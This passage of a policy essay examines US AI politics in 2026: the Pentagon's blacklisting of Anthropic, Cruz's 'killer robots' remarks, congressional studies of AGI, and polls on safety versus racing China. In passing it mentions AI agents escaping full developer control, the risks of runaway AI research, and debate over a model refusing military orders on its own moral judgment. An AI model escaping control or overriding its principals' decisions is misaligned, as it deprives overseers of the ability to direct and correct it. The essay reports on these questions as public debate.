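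A hawk can reasonably reply that these incidents did little damage and that engineers learn from accidents. But Aschenbrenner's weapon would be much more capable than those agents, and a close race would give its builders less time to fix their mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues add that developers could not repeatedly rehearse the later stages of runaway AI research without risking the disaster they wanted to prevent. The incidents do not prove that superintelligence would escape, but they do show that a company can build a powerful system without fully controlling it.

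Trump has said he is confident that people could intervene. Asked in September about the danger, he said there would always be some mechanism to stop a robot that someone did not like, according to El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act evidently do not think every model has such a mechanism.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

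In early 2026 the Pentagon worried about another kind of control, a supplier's power to limit how the military used its model. Anthropic wanted to restrict the use of its AI in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the subject of an interview that CSET lists as *Can the Military Prevent AI From Going Full Terminator?* (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei a deadline to allow unrestricted use. If he didn't, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon blacklisted it.

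In *The Government Can't Have Terminator Robots*, Dugan wrongly predicted that the label would cut Anthropic off from Amazon's and Google's data centres and that it would not survive as an American AI company. In June the administration was using export controls to keep foreigners away from a new Anthropic model, and in September Anthropic joined the White House accord. Officials had treated the company as an unreliable military supplier and, a few months later, as the maker of something too powerful to share, and both decisions fit the view of AI as a weapon.

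Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the government's position in May. He said in a conversation published by the Milken Institute (2026) that the Pentagon had long relied on one vendor for models in classified systems, and that this was not in its interest. That is a good argument for buying from several companies, but it does not explain why the Pentagon had to blacklist one of them.

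Military officers and safety advocates could disagree about whether a model's refusal to follow an order is a failure of control. One concern at a House roundtable was that a model's conclusions about "moral" behaviour might keep American forces from taking lethal action, according to an article on Rep. Min's website. An officer would consider such a model a defective weapon, while a safety advocate may see the refusal as a safeguard working as intended. Few safety advocates, however, would want a model to decide for itself which orders to follow.

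Autonomous weapons are a different problem from misaligned AGI, because a drone that picks its own targets can be working exactly as its designers intended. Lawmakers and commentators disagree about these weapons, but they do not split neatly along party lines. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced a bill to write two existing Pentagon guidelines on AI into law, according to Townhall's *Lawmaker Introduces Measure to Restrict Military Artificial Intelligence Tech* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called for the United States to lead a coalition of powerful countries in banning fully autonomous weapons. Dugan, writing for the conservative Daily Caller News Foundation, also urged Congress to ban lethal robots.

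The conservative American Enterprise Institute argued that no treaty would stop autonomous weapons. It said the choice was whether the United States would develop them "on our terms" or on an adversary's terms during a crisis, according to the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* This argument again treats AI as a race, and it is stronger for these weapons than for superintelligence because armies already use simpler autonomous weapons and can test new ones before relying on them.

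The Pentagon had not softened its public tone by September. As executives called for a slowdown, it posted a graphic promoting "AI-First" and "Americanism, not effective altruism", the Los Angeles Times reported.

### Studies, tests and inquiries

Congress has been more willing to study AGI than to build or restrict it. The defense act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, led by the deputy secretary and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must consider how AGI might develop, what adversaries are doing, and how the military should adopt and oversee it, and must report by the end of January 2027. Hawks who see uncontrolled AI as a threat and those who see it as a weapon could both support the provision, which probably made it easier to pass.

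The June 2026 order on frontier models, which provides for tests of their cyber abilities, also suits both views. A model that can break into networks is useful to American hackers, dangerous in Chinese hands, and harder to contain if it goes wrong. But the tests are voluntary. Testing a model's abilities also doesn't show what it will try to do, so the order is better suited to judging a weapon than to detecting a misaligned system.

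In September 2026, Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He is a clear example of a hawk who treats an American company's loss of control of its AI as a danger in itself, though his distrust of large technology companies may explain the inquiry better than his views on China do.

### Cruz and the "killer robots"

The best-known statement of the weapon view came from Ted Cruz. *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All* (Nellis, 2026) quoted a Politico interview from that week in which he said "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots." It presented this as his whole argument, but a longer version that El Destape published in Spanish included his reasons. Cruz said that China was developing AI without safety limits and was about six months behind. If the government shut down the American industry, he said, China would catch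 up, take a large lead and leave the United States without the tools to defend itself. He also said there had to be a balance. El Destape's opening sentence made the remark sound worse by presenting it as a preference about which country's robots should end humanity.

Cruz had used the line before, on his podcast in 2025. Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* reported that he asked Elon Musk about the danger of killer robots annihilating humanity. Musk put the chance at 10% or 20% within a decade. Cruz replied that the country was in a race with China and that he would rather the robots were American, according to the transcript in PolitiQuote's *We're in a race to win AI*. Government Technology took his reply to mean that the risk was worth taking to beat China.

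Cruz's remark means something different in each setting. In the Politico interview, he was talking about defending the country against Chinese AI, and his preference makes sense if American robots obey American orders. On the podcast, he was responding to the possibility that robots would kill everyone, in which case it would hardly matter who had built them.

He does not seem to believe that the danger comes only from China. Libertatea reported that in the same week as the Politico interview, he called AI a "catastrophic risk" on the television programme *The View* and said a former Anthropic researcher's warning had worried him greatly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both* presents acceleration and risk management as compatible. The bill he was negotiating with John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would let officials block an unsafe American model, which makes sense only if an American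 system can endanger Americans.

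## What voters think about racing China

Most American voters want the United States to lead in AI and to keep the technology from its adversaries, so they broadly agree with the hawks on those points. But they don't seem to agree that the race is a reason to go without safety rules. When pollsters make them choose between speed and safety, more choose safety, and this is usually true of Republicans too. The margin depends a great deal on the question.

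### How much leading matters

In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, counting people who lean towards each party. The gap between age groups was wider, with 56% of people over 64 and 26% of those under 30 saying so.

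RAND reported what looks like much stronger support from a survey of 2,000 people in spring 2025. It asked them to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10, and 72% gave at least a 6. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), that became a "resounding yes" to the idea that AI is a contest the country must win. But a 6 is barely above the middle of the scale. If Pew had also counted the people who answered "somewhat important", its figure would have been higher than RAND's:

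43% + 34% = 77%

Only 37% of RAND's respondents gave a 10. The two surveys probably found much the same thing: about three-quarters of Americans see some value in leading, and roughly four in ten feel strongly about it.

People who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, but they were no more worried than others about China taking the lead. RAND concluded that this worry comes from how people see China in general. Other polling shows that distrust of China is widespread. The Reagan Foundation's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025) polled 2,507 adults in October and November. The Washington Times (2025) reported that nearly half named China as the greatest threat to the United States and just over a quarter named Russia.

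Americans still consider competing with China a fairly low priority for AI policy. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, two weeks after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competing with China that highly.

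Many people also misjudge who is ahead. Tests of public models put American developers several months in front, but Pew found that 36% of people thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. Politicians who warn about losing the lead are therefore often talking to voters who think the country has already lost it.

### Keeping AI from China

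Chip controls have support in both parties. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, surveyed 1,007 likely voters and found that 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported export controls on AI software and hardware (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). That was the widest party gap in the survey. When the institute asked about keeping AI from American adversaries, without using the words "export controls", 74% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats were in favor. The survey included only about 340 Republicans, so that three-point difference could easily be chance. Some Democrats may support the aim but distrust export controls, or associate trade restrictions with President Trump.

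These views have been fairly steady. TIME reported that 63% of voters in the institute's June 2024 poll wanted to make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China. The institute found the same share in January 2025, according to Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds*. American Compass, a conservative think tank that wants less trade with China, also found widespread opposition to exporting advanced AI chips. The parties disagreed about much else in its survey. Nearly 60% of Americans wanted to prevent Chinese investment in the United States, but 58% of Democrats wanted to encourage it.

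Voters divide a little differently from Congress. Democratic leaders such as Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren have attacked Trump's chip sales more openly than most Republicans have, but Republican voters care more than Democratic voters about leading and support export controls more strongly. Republican members who kept quiet about the H200 were probably more worried about Trump than about their voters' views on chips. Still, broad questions like these can't show whether voters would ban a particular chip. Few people have an opinion on processing thresholds, and someone who opposes selling China "advanced" chips might accept the sale of an older one.

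### Safety against speed

The result most favourable to safety rules came from a 2025 Gallup survey commissioned by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group with an interest in competition. Eric Schmidt founded it to continue the work of his national commission on AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80% of respondents wanted the government to maintain its safety and data-security rules for AI, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans and independents.

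In the same survey 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A good many people must therefore have wanted both. Even if the two groups overlapped as little as possible, the share would be:

79% + 80% − 100% = 59%

Gallup's wording made the cautious answer easy to give. Gallup paired AI safety with data security, which covers ordinary worries about hacking and privacy, and referred to maintaining rules, which suggests that they already exist and work. It also did not mention who might benefit if American development slowed.

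Other pollsters have mentioned China in their questions. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Fox uses one Democratic and one Republican polling firm, which makes a partisan slant less likely. In March 2026, the polling outlet Napolitan News (2026) asked whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow countries like China to become the world leader. In May, Fox asked another 1,002 voters whether regulation should put the public interest or innovation first, but did not mention China in the choice (Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

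| Poll | Does the question mention China? | Chose caution | Chose speed or lighter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup), 2025 | No | 80% | 9% |
| Balara (Fox News), December 2025 | Yes, as a reason for speed | About 80% | About 20% |
| Napolitan News, March 2026 | Yes, as the possible winner | 43% | 33% |
| Balara (Fox News), May 2026 | No | 80% | 19% |

Mentioning China evidently does not change the result by itself, since the two Fox questions got almost the same answers. The result seems to depend on whether voters are told that the United States could lose its lead by being cautious. In the December Fox question, staying ahead of China was only a reason to go fast, so a voter could choose the careful approach and still assume that America would win. Napolitan linked strict regulation to a possible Chinese victory, and the margin for caution was smaller, at ten points.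 Napolitan also asked voters to choose between "limited" and "strict" regulation, which left out the moderate rules that many people would prefer, and 23% said they were not sure.

Even that wording did not produce a majority for speed. Change Research, a firm that polls mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, put a blunter question to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules even if they might give China the lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more of them wanted the rules than opposed them. In the Napolitan poll, Republicans were more worried than Democrats about limited regulation, by 48% to 42%. That result doesn't fit the other polls, so it shouldn't be given much weight.

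Voters answer differently when asked only to choose between winning and losing, because the question leaves out the downsides of winning. Hardly anyone would choose to lose to China if winning had no downsides. Both kinds of answer appear in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a mid-September survey of 2,051 respondents. Most wanted AI development to slow down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China.

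Those answers may be compatible, since someone could want both countries to slow down with America still in front, which is roughly what Amodei proposed. But many respondents had probably not thought about the two questions together. In June 2024, TIME reported on an AI Policy Institute poll that offered voters something close to Amodei's plan. In that poll, 50% wanted to use the American lead to enforce safety limits and 23% wanted to outpace China. This is some evidence that the lead-time argument appeals to voters as well as to the lobbyists who make it, though the institute, which wrote the question, favours such limits.

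Voters who support American safety rules may not accept an agreement with China. In the May Fox poll, voters split 51% to 49% on coordinating AI rules with other countries. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans preferred the United States to act independently. "Other countries" could mean Britain or Japan, so support for an agreement with China might well be lower.

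### Who pays for the polls

Poll sponsors choose the questions, and some have an obvious stake in the answers. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of musicians, actors, writers and others whose work AI threatens. The survey found guardrails and copyright protection more popular than leading China in technology. The AI Policy Institute found 78% support for mandatory safety standards and 8% for no regulation, but the no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal use on the user, which few opponents of regulation would defend in that form.

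The institute also recruited its respondents from online panels that people choose to join. Pew, AP-NORC and the Annenberg Public Policy Center use randomly recruited panels, which are generally more reliable, and their results still show a similar pattern. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Annenberg surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI Topline*, 2026).

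In Gallup's survey, 80% of respondents accepted slower AI development. The survey is the strongest evidence on this point because its sponsor exists to help the United States compete with China and had little reason to want that result.

### Experiments on the race frame

Polls differ in wording, date and sample, so comparing them is a weak way to measure the effect of the race frame. A good experiment would ask similar groups the same question but describe AI as a race with China to only one of them. Nobody appears to have published a recent, good-quality experiment of this kind. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out an experiment on whether people prefer rules that favour safety or innovation, and whether they prefer national or international rules, but none of its main hypotheses is about China.

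The closest is an older experiment in a 2019 report from GovAI, then a research group at Oxford. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes how it worked:

1. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning.
2. Some people, chosen at random, also read one of three short articles. The first quoted a national security official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave a similar warning from Stephen Hawking and appealed to common humanity.
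3. Everyone then said how far they agreed with two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages.

The article about staying ahead of China barely changed anyone's views. The Musk article reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, but the Hawking article had no clear effect, so it is hard to tell whether the argument or the messenger made the difference. Many people saw no conflict between military investment and cooperation. The correlation between support for the two was only −0.05, so supporters of military investment were about as likely as anyone else to support cooperation.

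Everyone in the experiment, even the people who read no article, had been told about an arms race. The experiment therefore tested whether further arguments moved people who had already heard the race frame, and it cannot show the effect of the frame itself. It also took place before ChatGPT was released, when few Americans had used a chatbot and the chip controls did not exist.

In a survey from 2024 or earlier, America's New Majority Project, a Republican polling operation linked to the former House speaker Newt Gingrich, asked people about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and then asked again. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, while 50% still wanted limits. This suggests that the threat of China can persuade some people, at least briefly. But respondents can guess which answer a pollster wants when it repeats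 a question right after a warning. Measuring that effect would require a second group that answered twice without the warning. In a real campaign, opponents of the China argument would also have a chance to reply.

### What the November exit poll measured

More than half of voters in the 2026 midterms said in NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Lau and colleagues took this as a mandate for Congress to act on AI, but acknowledged it was unclear what form the action would take.

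The exit poll did not measure views on China, and it combined AI with data centres, which many people know mainly as a proposed building near their homes. Someone who voted against a local data centre may have no opinion on frontier models or Nvidia's exports. Even opposition to data centres depends on the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 57% of voters would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one with no AI rules, but only 38% would if it came with safety requirements and job protections.

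The Democrats' victory does not show that voters preferred their AI policy. Labow reported that five weeks before the election, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. But only 31% approved of Trump's handling of the issue. The New York Times published the spying allegations about Jensen Huang's associate five days before the vote, but the exit-poll finding cannot show whether they changed anyone's mind.
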